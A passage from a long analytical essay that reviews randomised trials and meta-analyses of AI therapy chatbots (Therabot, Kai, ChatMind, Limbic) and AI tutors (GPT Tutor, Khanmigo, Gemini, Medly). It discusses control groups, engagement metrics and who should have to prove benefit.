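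Nicholas Jacobson, the senior author, compared the results to those of the best cognitive therapy from human therapists. But the trial had no group that saw a therapist, so his comparison depends on other studies with different patients. *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) described the result more precisely, as an improvement over a waitlist. C4TBH's summary says future trials should include an active control and a comparison with the same amount of in-person therapy.

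A much larger trial did include human therapists. It tested Kai, a chatbot used through messaging services such as WhatsApp. *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026) reports that researchers randomly divided 995 Israeli university students with mild to moderate distress into three groups of about 330. For 12 weeks, one group used Kai, another attended weekly 90-minute group therapy with licensed psychologists, and the third was on a waiting list. The lead author, Anat Shoshani, is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai, which makes the chatbot.

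At the end, Kai users reported less anxiety than either of the other groups. They were also less depressed than the waitlist group, but HCPLive, a medical news site, reports that after statistical adjustment they did no better on depression than the therapy group.

Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) report the scores behind the anxiety result in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, apparently for 977 of the same students. On the GAD-7, which runs from 0 to 21, Kai users improved from 7.2 to 6.3. The therapy and waitlist groups both got worse, from about 7.5 to 8.7, so more than half of Kai's two-point advantage came from the other students getting worse. Data collection began in April 2025, so the programme probably overlapped with the war between Israel and Iran that June.

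Keeping anxious students from getting worse in wartime is a real benefit. But the group therapy did no more for anxiety than waiting did, so doing better than group therapy does not show that Kai matches an effective treatment. The therapy groups were also large, with about 20 members each, and students could not turn to them at any hour, such as late on the night before an exam.

The trial has other weaknesses. The team publicly registered its plan about a month after data collection began, which makes it harder for outsiders to check that the plan didn't change. By the three-month follow-up, 36% of the students had stopped responding. Dolan also reports that Kai users became less likely to say they would seek traditional therapy, which is good only if they no longer needed it. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani et al., 2026) concludes that conversational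 AI may be a "scalable resource" within mental health care. That is reasonable for mildly distressed students, as long as the resource includes the licensed clinicians who review the conversations that Kai's software flags.

### Trials against a cheaper alternative

In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) tested whether a specialised therapy app works better than ChatGPT, which people can use for free. Their trial included 147 English-speaking adults who were not in psychiatric treatment. The researchers asked one group to complete nine sessions over three weeks with ChatMind, an app based on a short talking therapy focused on finding solutions. They asked a second group to have nine conversations with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them. A third group used no chatbot. The researchers recruited some participants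 through a wellness app owned by ChatMind's parent company.

The same improvement looks strong or weak depending on what it is compared with. The changes below come from the team's statistical model, and the effect sizes are based on a standard deviation of about 5.7 points.

| Group | Change in PHQ-9 score | ChatMind's advantage | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatMind | Fell by 2.0 | | |
| No chatbot | Rose by 0.6 | 2.67 | 0.47 |
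| ChatGPT | Fell by 1.8 | 0.19 | 0.03 |

ChatMind users improved by the same 2 points in both comparisons. If the company had compared them only with the no-chatbot group, it could have reported an effect as large as that of many psychotherapies, even though ChatMind users did little better than the ChatGPT group. Both results are correct, but only the comparison with ChatGPT helps someone decide whether to pay for ChatMind.

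The trial does not prove that the two chatbots are equally good. The margin of error is wide, from ChatMind being 2.6 points better to 2.2 points worse, because the team planned a pilot that could reliably detect only very large differences. Many people also dropped out. The paper's text implies that 37% did not complete the final survey, while one table lists 52% as dropouts. Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group.

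It is also uncertain whether either chatbot made a difference people would notice. The team cites 3.3 points as the smallest PHQ-9 change that usually matters to patients, and neither chatbot reached it. On a second questionnaire, which also asks how much depression interferes with daily life, neither did significantly better than no chatbot.

Limbic, whose telephone service is in the FDA's TEMPO pilot, ran a larger trial of an earlier app. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, randomly assigned 540 American adults with raised anxiety or depression scores to the app or a digital workbook. Both covered the same therapy exercises, but the app delivered them through conversation. Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, co-wrote the paper. About 83% of each group completed the last survey, six weeks later.

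App users spent an average of 61 minutes with their material, and workbook users spent 16. But depression scores fell by 2.67 points in the app group and 2.68 in the workbook group, and anxiety scores fell by 2.46 and 3.13 points. The two groups did not differ significantly in how fast they improved. Limbic's usage records alone would have made the app look almost four times as good as the workbook.

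It is also hard to believe that 16 minutes of reading over six weeks caused all of the workbook group's improvement, even though a tenth of the group printed the workbook and may have read it on paper. Some of these people would have recovered anyway, and without a waitlist group the trial cannot show how many. The researchers point out that participants who spent longer on the material improved faster, but people who already feel better may find the exercises easier to do.

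The Limbic and ChatMind teams had each predicted that their product would reduce symptoms more than the alternative, but neither found that it did. Even a well-informed maker can therefore learn something unexpected from a trial against a real alternative.

### What the pooled results add

Meta-analyses should give a steadier answer than single trials, but so far their averages hide large differences. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled 14 randomised trials and found an average effect of 0.30 on problems such as depression and anxiety. The confidence interval ran from 0.004 to 0.59, barely excluding zero.

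The prediction interval, the estimated range in which the true effect would probably fall in a new setting, was far wider, from −0.85 to 1.67. That range runs from serious harm to a benefit much larger than psychotherapy usually achieves. One reason it is so wide is that the trials tested very different things. In one, ChatGPT helped explain knee surgery to patients before they consented. Another took place in an English-speaking course. The reviewers also judged the overall risk of bias to be moderate, and they excluded any trial whose comparison group used a chatbot.

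A second meta-analysis from December 2025, *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025), separated chatbots built on large language models from older ones that follow scripted rules. The scripted chatbots had a small but statistically significant effect on depression (0.27). The estimate for language models was higher (0.41), but its margin of error ran from −0.73 to 1.55. That range includes zero, so the evidence was firmer for the scripted chatbots, which companies were abandoning.

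Newer reviews have narrowed the range for depression. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, published in November 2026, pooled ten trials and found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.17 to 0.62. An effect of 0.40 would be 2 points on the PHQ-9 if scores have a standard deviation of 5. About two-thirds of the variation between the trials reflected real differences rather than chance. For anxiety, the review found essentially no effect across eight trials, which makes Kai's result on anxiety look unusual.

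A June 2026 review, *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, found a similar average effect on depression, 0.46, but even more variation. Its reported p-value of 0.01 is inconsistent with its margin of error, which includes zero, and it is safer to rely on the margin of error.

Few trials have compared one conversational program with another. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, an October 2026 review of studies in university students, found effect sizes of about 0.4 for depression and anxiety when the comparison group got little or nothing. It also covers two trials that compared MYLO with ELIZA. MYLO asks questions to help people think through a problem, while ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, mostly turns a user's statements back into questions. MYLO showed no reliable advantage.

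The pattern is less clear in *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, from May 2026. The chatbots' effect on anxiety was 0.28 against passive controls and 0.18 against active ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Contrary to what sceptics would usually expect, trials with a low risk of bias showed the largest benefit, 0.55, compared with 0.22 for those with a high risk.

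An August 2026 meta-analysis by Leung, Johnson and colleagues, *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, reviewed 66 studies of general-purpose models. Its pooled results measure how accurately the models detect mental health problems, not how well they provide therapy. GPT-4 correctly identified about 83% of people with a problem and about 77% of people without one. Only seven of the 66 studies collected new data as people used the models, and the team concluded that the evidence was too uncertain to support routine unsupervised use, including for therapy.

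### Expectations and sham chatbots

When patients know which treatment they are getting and score their own symptoms, hope alone can lower their scores. Most participants in the ChatMind trial began with a favourable view of AI therapy, and those with the most favourable views were more likely to complete the final survey. The results therefore rely heavily on people who expected AI to help.

Druart, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, set out a plan for reviewing how researchers choose comparison groups. They argue that language models may raise expectations more than older apps because the models' replies seem empathetic and personal. A sham chatbot may therefore have to look like the real one, send similar notifications and take up as much time.

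A sham chatbot that only makes pleasant conversation may still provide part of the treatment. Zhang and colleagues found that chatbots designed mainly for company and emotional support had larger effects than those designed for specific tasks. The finding comes from comparing different trials, so it is only suggestive.

A sham chatbot is also hard to keep inert, because a language model is likely to respond to a participant who describes a panic attack by suggesting slow breathing or another technique that therapists teach. Researchers can instruct it not to, but a chatbot that keeps avoiding the subject will seem odd, and participants may guess that they have the sham. The sham needs the same crisis safeguards as the real product, because it would be unethical to let it respond badly to a suicidal participant.

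Woebot Health avoided some of these problems by comparing two versions of its own chatbot. *Safety and User Experience* describes a two-week trial in which 81 people used a version with generative AI and 79 used one with scripted replies. The trial was double-blind, which is very rare in this field. This design can show whether generative AI adds anything, but not whether Woebot works, because the trial would find no difference between the versions if both were equally effective or if both were useless.

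Researchers can make an imperfect sham more informative by asking participants, after the first session, which version they think they have and how much they expect it to help. If the benefit appears only among people who guessed correctly, expectation is a likely explanation. Researchers can also use assessors who do not know which version each participant received, and measure daily functioning, as the FDA's advisers wanted. Expectation probably affects daily functioning less than it affects mood scores.

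### From one product to another

Therabot's trial tested an app supported by research staff. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and another 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. If 100,000 similar people used the app and needed help at the same rate, staff would have to step in about 14,000 times over safety alone. A company that released the app without such staff would be selling something the trial did not test. Michael Heinz, the study's first author, said that no generative AI was ready to work fully on its own in mental health.

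The ChatMind trial offers some support for applying Therabot's results to other chatbots, since a general chatbot and a specialised one produced similar improvements. Perhaps any fluent, patient chatbot helps a little. But results vary too much across the pooled trials for a company without its own trial to rely on the average. If effects follow a bell curve, Zhang and colleagues' prediction interval implies that the true effect would be zero or worse in roughly three of ten new settings. Some of that variation comes from differences between patients and comparison groups. The rest may come from differences between the products, but companies cannot tell whether it does without testing their own.

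Evidence also goes out of date quickly. The ChatGPT group in Kuta and colleagues' trial mostly used GPT-4o, more than a year before the paper appeared. Leung and colleagues warn that findings from older models may not reflect the abilities or risks of newer ones. A company could test a major update by randomly assigning users to either the old version or the new one, much as Woebot Health did. If the two versions are equally good, a trial of about 800 people would have an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of 0.2 standard deviations or more. A company with a popular app could enrol that many people in days.

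Claims about more severe illness are the hardest to support. The Kai trial excluded people who were acutely suicidal, had psychosis, or were already in therapy or on psychiatric medication. Only about a third of its participants scored above the usual cut-off for depression. The Limbic trial excluded people who reported a risk of harming themselves or others. The main exception is the Therabot trial, whose participants had more serious conditions but also had the research team to protect them. None of these trials supports selling an unsupervised chatbot to people with severe depression.

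Results may also differ within the milder group. Kai's advantage over the waitlist on anxiety was 2.9 points among lonelier students and 1.1 among the least lonely. The lonelier students also used it about twice as much. A company that tested its product on lonely students could overestimate how much it helps less lonely people.

### What each view would accept as proof

The five views would ask for different trials, mainly because they want to compare the product with different things.

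| View | Comparison | Result that would settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Proof before release | A sham chatbot and a waitlist, among people with a diagnosis | Independent researchers find a benefit over the sham that patients notice and that lasts for months |
| Proof of claims only | Whatever the advertisement implies | A benefit as large as the one advertised, for the people the advertisement addresses |
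| Critics must show harm | No chatbot, or a version with stronger safeguards | Users have more crises, get worse or wait longer before seeking care |
| Provisional release | Patients whom a lottery assigns to start later | A benefit by a fixed deadline, on a version still in use |
| Evidence-based purchasing | The cheapest alternative the buyer could offer | Enough extra improvement to justify the extra cost |

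Therabot's trial would largely support an advertisement that said "better than waiting", but not "as good as a therapist". Limbic's trial provides close to the evidence a buyer needs. An insurer that cares only about symptoms would have little reason to pay more for the app than for the workbook, though one that wants people to keep using their material might. None of the four trials would satisfy someone who wants proof before release, because none used a sham control and all involved the maker's or developer's staff, or a sister company.

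One larger trial could provide evidence relevant to several views by randomly assigning people to the product, a sham version of it, a general chatbot or a waitlist. With 400 people in each group at the end, researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two groups. If a third of participants dropped out, they would need to recruit 2,400.

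A trial of 2,400 people appears affordable, judging by Limbic's. Limbic ran a six-week trial with 540 people between early June and mid-July 2024, paying them £9 an hour to answer surveys and a £3 bonus for completing them all. If each survey took 15 minutes, it paid participants about £10,000 at most, and the same rate for 2,400 people would come to about £45,000. Staff, independent assessors and round-the-clock safety cover would cost much more. Human therapists would add to the cost. Group therapy in the Kai trial took roughly 300 hours of psychologists' time. Even so, the total would probably be a small fraction of $30 million, Prasad and Makary's low estimate for a pivotal drug trial. The larger trial would still be far too small to show whether the chatbot changes the risk of suicide.

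## What trials of AI tutoring have shown

Researchers can test an AI tutor by taking it away and giving pupils an exam, a method with no close equivalent in therapy. In the trials so far, vendors' usual evidence, such as login counts, satisfaction scores and pupils' work with the tutor open, has often not reliably predicted what pupils can later do alone. This evidence would be enough for a buyer if it did.

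### With the tutor and without it

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a Stanford University review (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), covered 818 papers collected by October 2025 and found only 20 with strong evidence of cause and effect. Fourteen of those looked at students using AI themselves. Seven of the fourteen took place in universities and seven in secondary schools outside the United States, so the review found no strong study of American schoolchildren using AI.

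Students generally did better work while they had the AI, but their results on later tests without it were mixed. In Brazil, AI feedback on practice essays raised pupils' scores in an important writing exam. At an American university, automated feedback and a tutoring chatbot improved students' mathematics homework but not their exam scores. Students also tended to enjoy working with AI, including in a German experiment where those who used a chatbot for research reasoned less well than those who used a search engine.

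The best-known experiment, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024), gave nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school one of three ways to practise mathematics. Some used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which gave hints designed by teachers and withheld the answers. The rest had only their textbooks. All then took a closed-book exam. The table compares each AI group with the textbook group.

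| Group | Practice grades, with AI | Exam grades, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) converts the exam results into effect sizes of −0.19 for GPT Base and −0.01 for GPT Tutor. GPT Tutor's hints prevented the harm, but pupils who got them learned no more than pupils with a textbook. A company that saw only the practice grades would have thought both products worked.

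Both products ran on GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so the figures are a poor guide to what a current tutor would achieve. But newer models may cause the same loss, because pupils used GPT Base as a "crutch" during practice, and a better model can do even more of a pupil's work.

A seller could advertise an AI tutor's gains in practice even if its pupils do worse on a later exam. Suppose a company tests Abacus, an AI maths tutor, with 200 pupils who all score about 40 out of 100 on a first exam. Half of them practise with Abacus for a month and half practise without it. The Abacus group solves 8 out of 10 practice problems and the other group solves 5. On a final exam without help, the Abacus group averages 54 and the other group 60. With a standard deviation of 20, Abacus has an effect size of −0.30 on exam scores.

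| What the company might say | Is it true? |
|---|---|
| "Pupils solve 60% more practice problems with Abacus" | Yes, but many parents would take it to mean that pupils learn more |
| "Exam scores rose 35% after a month with Abacus" | Yes, but they rose 50% without it |
| "Abacus improves exam results" | No |

US advertising law covers implied claims, so the first two statements could be misleading even though the numbers are correct. The company might also believe them, because its own records would show good practice scores and rising exam scores. Only the comparison group would show that pupils had done worse than they would have without the tutor.

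### How students use a chatbot

A plain chatbot does not always reduce learning. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They let some of the students, chosen at random, use AI, and nearly all of those who used it chose ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the students who had been allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than the others. A week later they were still 0.21 standard deviations ahead, though a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

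Some of the immediate gain may have come from cheating, because students with access to AI were more likely to break the rules of the first test. When the researchers left out students who admitted cheating, the effect fell to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later.

The benefit seemed to depend on what students asked the chatbot to do. Most asked it to explain things. About 9% of those who used it had it do the work for them, and graders rated their essays 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI. That advantage was gone when they wrote another essay without help a week later. This group probably had fewer than ten students, and they chose how to use the chatbot, so the comparison is only suggestive. But randomized experiments also suggest that how students use AI matters. Contractor and Reyes found six that steered some learners away from simply getting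 answers, and in four of them those learners did better on later tests.

Students judged the effect of AI poorly. Those who had worked without it guessed that it would have raised their score on the second test by about 25 percentage points, more than six times the actual gain of 3.9. Those with access to AI guessed the gain about right, but right after studying they had rated their knowledge no higher than the other group did, even though they scored better. A satisfaction survey could therefore exaggerate a benefit or miss one.

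The experiment also fixed the time available, and most students used all of it, whereas a pupil who gets homework answers from a chatbot can stop early. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 secondary pupils in a Chinese county over 30 months. After pupils started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and the time they spent on each assignment fell from 64 minutes to 45. Within six months, their scores in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. The losses were concentrated among the roughly 80% of AI users who finished so quickly and scored so highly on homework that they had probably copied the answers. Users who spent as long on homework as other pupils lost little.

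This was not a randomised trial. Pupils decided when to start using AI and reported the date themselves, and a pupil who is losing interest in school might both turn to AI and do worse in exams. The size of the loss is another reason for caution, at 1.4 standard deviations of pupils' average exam scores, or about seven times the loss in Turkey. Strömberg and colleagues explain that averaging across subjects roughly doubles the figure, but even half of it would be very large.

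Randomised evidence supports the direction of the result, if not its size. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes three experiments by Liu and colleagues in which AI helped people with mathematics and reading tasks, but they then persisted less and performed worse without it. Contractor and Reyes, however, pooled 14 earlier studies of AI and learning and found an average effect size of 0.19, which is respectable given that the median in a large collection of education trials is 0.10. But the average covers products as different as GPT Base and purpose-built tutors, so it is weak evidence about any one of them.

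### Usage and satisfaction as evidence

Khan Academy, a non-profit that runs a free learning website, launched its AI tutor Khanmigo in 2023 after getting early access to GPT-4. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, tested it over two school years in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. In each school, they randomly chose one or two grades in which struggling pupils would practise mathematics on Khan Academy during daily remedial sessions, with Khanmigo available. Khanmigo asked guiding questions and withheld answers. Pupils in the other grades had their usual remedial lessons, often with different software.

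The programme raised scores by an estimated 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, but the true effect could be close to zero. Other research has found similar gains from Khan Academy practice without AI, so the scores are not evidence that Khanmigo added much.

Records from the second year help explain why. 96% of pupils sent Khanmigo at least one message, but the typical pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days and in only 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Many of the rest were bare answers, clicks on suggested prompts, or replies such as "idk".

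Khan Academy wrote on its blog that the number to "anchor on" was 0.14, the estimated effect of participating for all of the second year, when pupils practised more. The figure is reasonable for a school that expects pupils to stay in the programme all year, but it would be too high if pupils who left kept some of the benefit. It also measures the combined effect of Khan Academy and Khanmigo, so using it to advertise AI tutoring would credit the tutor with gains that probably came from the practice.

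In other schools, many pupils never tried the tutor. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials with 355 primary school pupils who all had access to an AI reading tutor. A lottery gave some of them a human helper to encourage them. Among pupils without a helper, 39% in one district and 47% in the other never used the tutor, although the schools had set aside time for it. Average use was two to five minutes a week, while the provider recommended at least 30. Helpers added one to four minutes, and reading scores did not improve.

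These trials tested the effect of the helpers, so they cannot show whether the software teaches reading to children who use it properly. The National Student Support Accelerator's *Research on AI Tutoring* (2026), a Stanford brief for school leaders, rates the effectiveness of AI tutoring without human support as "Unknown".

Robinson and colleagues also found that the pupils who used the tutor tended to be higher achievers already. When sellers compare heavy users with light ones, this difference can make a tutor look more effective than it is. Seesaw's *Turning AI Into Literacy Gains* (2026), a press release from a learning platform, reports a "powerful connection between engagement and achievement" among 3,254 pupils in Oklahoma. According to the company, the study meets the third ESSA tier, which is for correlational studies. The title credits AI with the gains, but even if the connection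 is real, it may exist because keen readers use Seesaw more.

Satisfaction can also stay flat while learning improves. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of AI tools that instructors designed for their own courses, such as practice tutors, coaching chatbots and simulated clients. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes between spring 2025 and spring 2026. A lottery decided which classes started immediately and which waited a term. The researchers compared how each group's exam results had changed from earlier years, using only exams that students took without AI.

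Exam scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations when every student counted equally and by 0.26 when every class did. Course evaluations and measures of engagement, such as attendance and time spent online, did not detectably change. A company that judged these tools by engagement and ratings would have concluded that they had no effect. In a separate survey of the AI classes, however, students who said the tools had improved the course outnumbered those who said the tools had made it worse by 16 to 1. That survey had no comparison group, and fewer than half of the students answered.

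Li and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that AI can improve unaided learning, although the margin of error is wide. Instructors knew whether their class had the AI, and an instructor who designs both the practice tool and the exam may match them closely. The researchers reduced this risk by excluding classes whose exams had changed meaningfully. The result supports letting instructors build tools for their own courses, but it does not show that any particular product works, because the classes used many different tools.

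### Lessons that teachers lead

Low use is less of a problem when a teacher builds the AI into a lesson. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a World Bank programme in Nigeria that used Microsoft Copilot, then based on GPT-4, to teach English to first-year senior secondary pupils. allAfrica reports that 800 pupils came to computer labs after school twice a week in June and July 2024. A teacher introduced each topic before pupils used Copilot.

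De Simone and colleagues found a gain of 0.31 standard deviations after six weeks. But the sessions were extra lessons, and the pupils in them also had a teacher and a computer. The result is good evidence for the whole programme but weaker evidence for Copilot itself, since extra English lessons without AI might also have helped.

A newer trial in Sierra Leone avoided that problem by keeping lesson time the same. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) randomly assigned 48 mathematics classes, with 1,763 pupils, to standard teaching or to lessons that used Gemini's Guided Learning feature for half the time. Pupils worked in pairs on shared devices, and teachers prepared the prompts and led a discussion afterwards. The model was Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro for the rest. Teachers in both groups had the same training, and an outside firm wrote and ran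 the tests.

The Gemini classes gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49). Google and Fab AI equate this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress, which is hard to believe of an eight-week programme. This modest effect converts to so many years because pupils in poorer countries typically gain only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations in a year. Pupils who were already good at mathematics benefited most, so a school that bought Gemini to help those who had fallen behind might see smaller gains.

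AI can also help human tutors. *Tutor CoPilot* (2024) tested a tool that suggests what online tutors might say next, such as a guiding question. In a trial with 900 tutors, pupils whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master a session's topic. Fesler and colleagues report a larger benefit, 9 points, for pupils of lower-rated tutors. The tool cost about $20 per tutor per year, so even a small benefit could justify buying it. But the researchers roughly estimate that a full year with it might raise scores on a general mathematics test by only 0.024 standard deviations. A company could truthfully advertise the 4-point gain, but a school should expect very little change in year-end results.

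### Why good school evidence is hard to produce

Pupils in the same class share a teacher, a timetable and often a neighbourhood, so their results tend to rise and fall together. When researchers assign whole classes, each additional pupil in a class therefore adds less information than a pupil from somewhere else would. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (pupils per class − 1) × ρ

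Here ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. If it is 0.2, ten classes of 30 have a design effect of 1 + 29 × 0.2 = 6.8. A trial that assigns these 300 pupils by class is as informative as one that assigns about 44 pupils individually (300 ÷ 6.8). The Sierra Leone trial's margin of error is about what researchers would expect from 300 individually assigned pupils, although it had nearly six times as many. A small company can easily recruit a few enthusiastic schools, but it may learn almost nothing from a trial with so few.

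Most trials are also short. In *StudentBench* (2026), students preparing for the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school, spent an hour with an AI or human tutor and took a test straight afterwards. The two kinds of tutoring produced equivalent gains, defined as a difference of less than 0.25 standard deviations. That is an impressive result for one hour, but families hire human tutors for months, partly so that someone notices when a child stops trying. In Sierra Leone, the lessons ended on 5 December 2025. The researchers finished collecting data five days later, according to the AEA RCT Registry, a public record of trials, so nobody yet knows how much the pupils remembered the following term.

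Early gains can shrink quickly. Oreopoulos and Low mention a small companion experiment in which AI help made pupils more likely to get the next question right, but its effect on a short test a week later was small and could have been due to chance.

A trial's results also depend on which test it uses. A company that writes its own test can fill it with the kinds of questions its product teaches, and pupils will do better on it than on a general exam. Scores on an independent test can be inflated too. Khan Academy uses pupils' scores on the Tennessee district's regular mathematics test to choose their exercises, so their practice may have matched that test unusually well.

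*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports trials of Medly, an AI tutor for GCSE science, the exams that pupils in England take at about 16. Pupils who revised with Medly scored 0.33 standard deviations higher than those who revised as usual. But only 644 of the 929 pupils who took the first test took the second, and the missing pupils made up 33% of the comparison group and 28% of the Medly group. The result overstates Medly's benefit if the pupils missing from the comparison group were the able ones who saw no point in another test, and understates it if they were the weakest. The researchers cannot tell which from the scores they have.

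### A trial that could settle the dispute

A better trial would give all pupils the same practice software and switch on the AI tutor for a randomly chosen group. This would separate the tutor's effect from that of the practice, which the Tennessee trial could not do. Because pupils work on their own accounts, researchers could randomise them individually within each class and avoid most of the design effect. If the analysis adjusted for last year's scores, about 1,400 pupils would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. Some pupils would probably show their neighbours what the tutor had told them, so the researchers would have to watch for that.

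Independent researchers should run the trial and include every pupil in the lottery in the results, even those who never use the tutor. An outside body should write the exam. Pupils would take it without AI at the end of term and take a similar one several months later.

If pupils with the tutor did better on the later exam, the company could fairly claim that its AI helps children learn. If they did better only during practice, it could claim only that the AI helps with practice. If the two groups did equally well throughout, a school could buy the software without the AI, provided another trial had shown that the software worked better than ordinary lessons.

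The company would have to keep the tutor reasonably stable or record each change. Khan Academy redesigned Khanmigo in 2026 to start automatically during practice, because pupils were not asking for help, so the Tennessee results mostly apply to an older version. Oreopoulos and Low have yet to report on their second registered main outcome, Tennessee's annual state exam, which Khan Academy does not use to choose pupils' exercises. A gain on that exam would be stronger evidence that pupils had learned mathematics and not just become good at one kind of test.

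## Who must prove anything when no benefit is claimed

A school can ask Khan Academy for evidence that Khanmigo works because Khan Academy offers it as a tutor. A pupil who pastes an algebra problem into a general-purpose chatbot is using a product whose maker may have promised nothing about learning. Similarly, an adult who types about a bad week into ChatGPT instead of a therapy app may have been promised nothing about mental health. If only a claim of benefit creates a duty to prove benefit, nobody has to show that the pupil or the adult is better off.

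Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports that in February 2026, 10% of American adults (roughly 27 million people) used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% used them for companionship. Among adults under 30, 20% sought emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). KFF's poll found a higher figure, about three in ten, but it asked about mental or emotional health advice, which may include looking up symptoms.

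General-purpose products probably account for much of the emotional support people get from chatbots. Pew did not publish figures on which chatbots people used for support, but 44% of adults used ChatGPT for something and 24% used Google's Gemini, while only 3% used Character.ai, which is built around conversations with invented characters.

Schoolwork is an even more common use among teenagers. For *How Teens Use and View AI*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025. They found that 54% had used chatbots for help with schoolwork and 12% for emotional support. One in ten did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help.

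Much of this use is private. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) estimates that about 8.2 million young people used chatbots for mental health advice in 2025, and 63% of those surveyed had told nobody. If the advice is bad, a parent or doctor is unlikely to notice. The company that runs the chatbot may be the only other party with a record of the advice.

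### What a disclaimer does

Suppose one company sells a therapy app to 50,000 people and says that it relieves depression. Another runs a general chatbot that a million people use for the same purpose, and states in its terms of use that the chatbot is "not therapy". A claims-based rule requires a trial from the first company and nothing from the second. Yet in Kuta and colleagues' trial, ChatGPT users improved about as much as users of a specialised app. The rule also gives the first company a reason to drop its claim and add a disclaimer.

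There is a case for treating the two differently. The second company has not persuaded anyone to pay for a cure, and its disclaimer may lead some users to look for a professional. Drug law similarly lets doctors prescribe an approved drug for a use that is not on its label, and the maker does not have to run a trial of that use as long as it doesn't promote it. But a doctor who prescribes a drug this way has examined the patient and takes responsibility for the choice, and nobody does either when a teenager asks a chatbot about panic attacks.

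A claims-based duty also assumes that people use a product because of what the seller promises. In *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) found little public faith in the benefits. In June 2026, 36% of American adults thought chatbots did more to hurt than to help people who used them for depression, 17% thought they did more to help, and 33% were unsure. Adults under 30, who use chatbots for support the most, were the most likely to expect harm (41%). This suggests that advertising is not the main reason people turn to chatbots for support. It does not prove that people use chatbots they distrust, because the 23% of young adults who expected a benefit may largely be the ones who use them.

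American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) addresses the gap between what makers intend and what people do. It sorts consumer products into three groups:

- general-purpose AI chatbots, which make no mental health claims but which people use for support or company
- wellness apps that use generative AI, which are built for stress or emotional well-being but make no medical claims
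- wellness apps without AI, such as mindfulness courses and symptom trackers

The association puts ChatGPT and Character.AI in the first group and says such products have little or no evidence behind them. It adds that the studies suggesting benefits mostly concern apps built for mental health. Its example of a wellness app grounded in evidence-based theories is Woebot, which had shut down a few months earlier.

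Its main advice is not to rely on any of the three for psychotherapy. It says people may use them alongside professional care, and should tell the professional which ones they use. Many patients seem to be doing so. *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*, an American Psychological Association survey of more than 1,200 psychologists, reports that over three-quarters said their patients discussed AI in therapy. The association asks developers to display prominent disclaimers, encourage breaks and limit how much a chatbot remembers. It asks policymakers to set evidence-based standards for each group "regardless of intent".

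Psychologists have a commercial interest in discouraging substitutes for therapy, but the advisory is right that a disclaimer can warn users without releasing the company from having to study what its product does to them.

### Five possible triggers

If claims do not trigger the duty to produce evidence of benefit, the trigger could be the product's design features, its foreseeable use, its known use or its number of users. State legislators have tried versions of several of these, mostly to decide who must follow safety rules, but the same triggers could determine who must produce that evidence.

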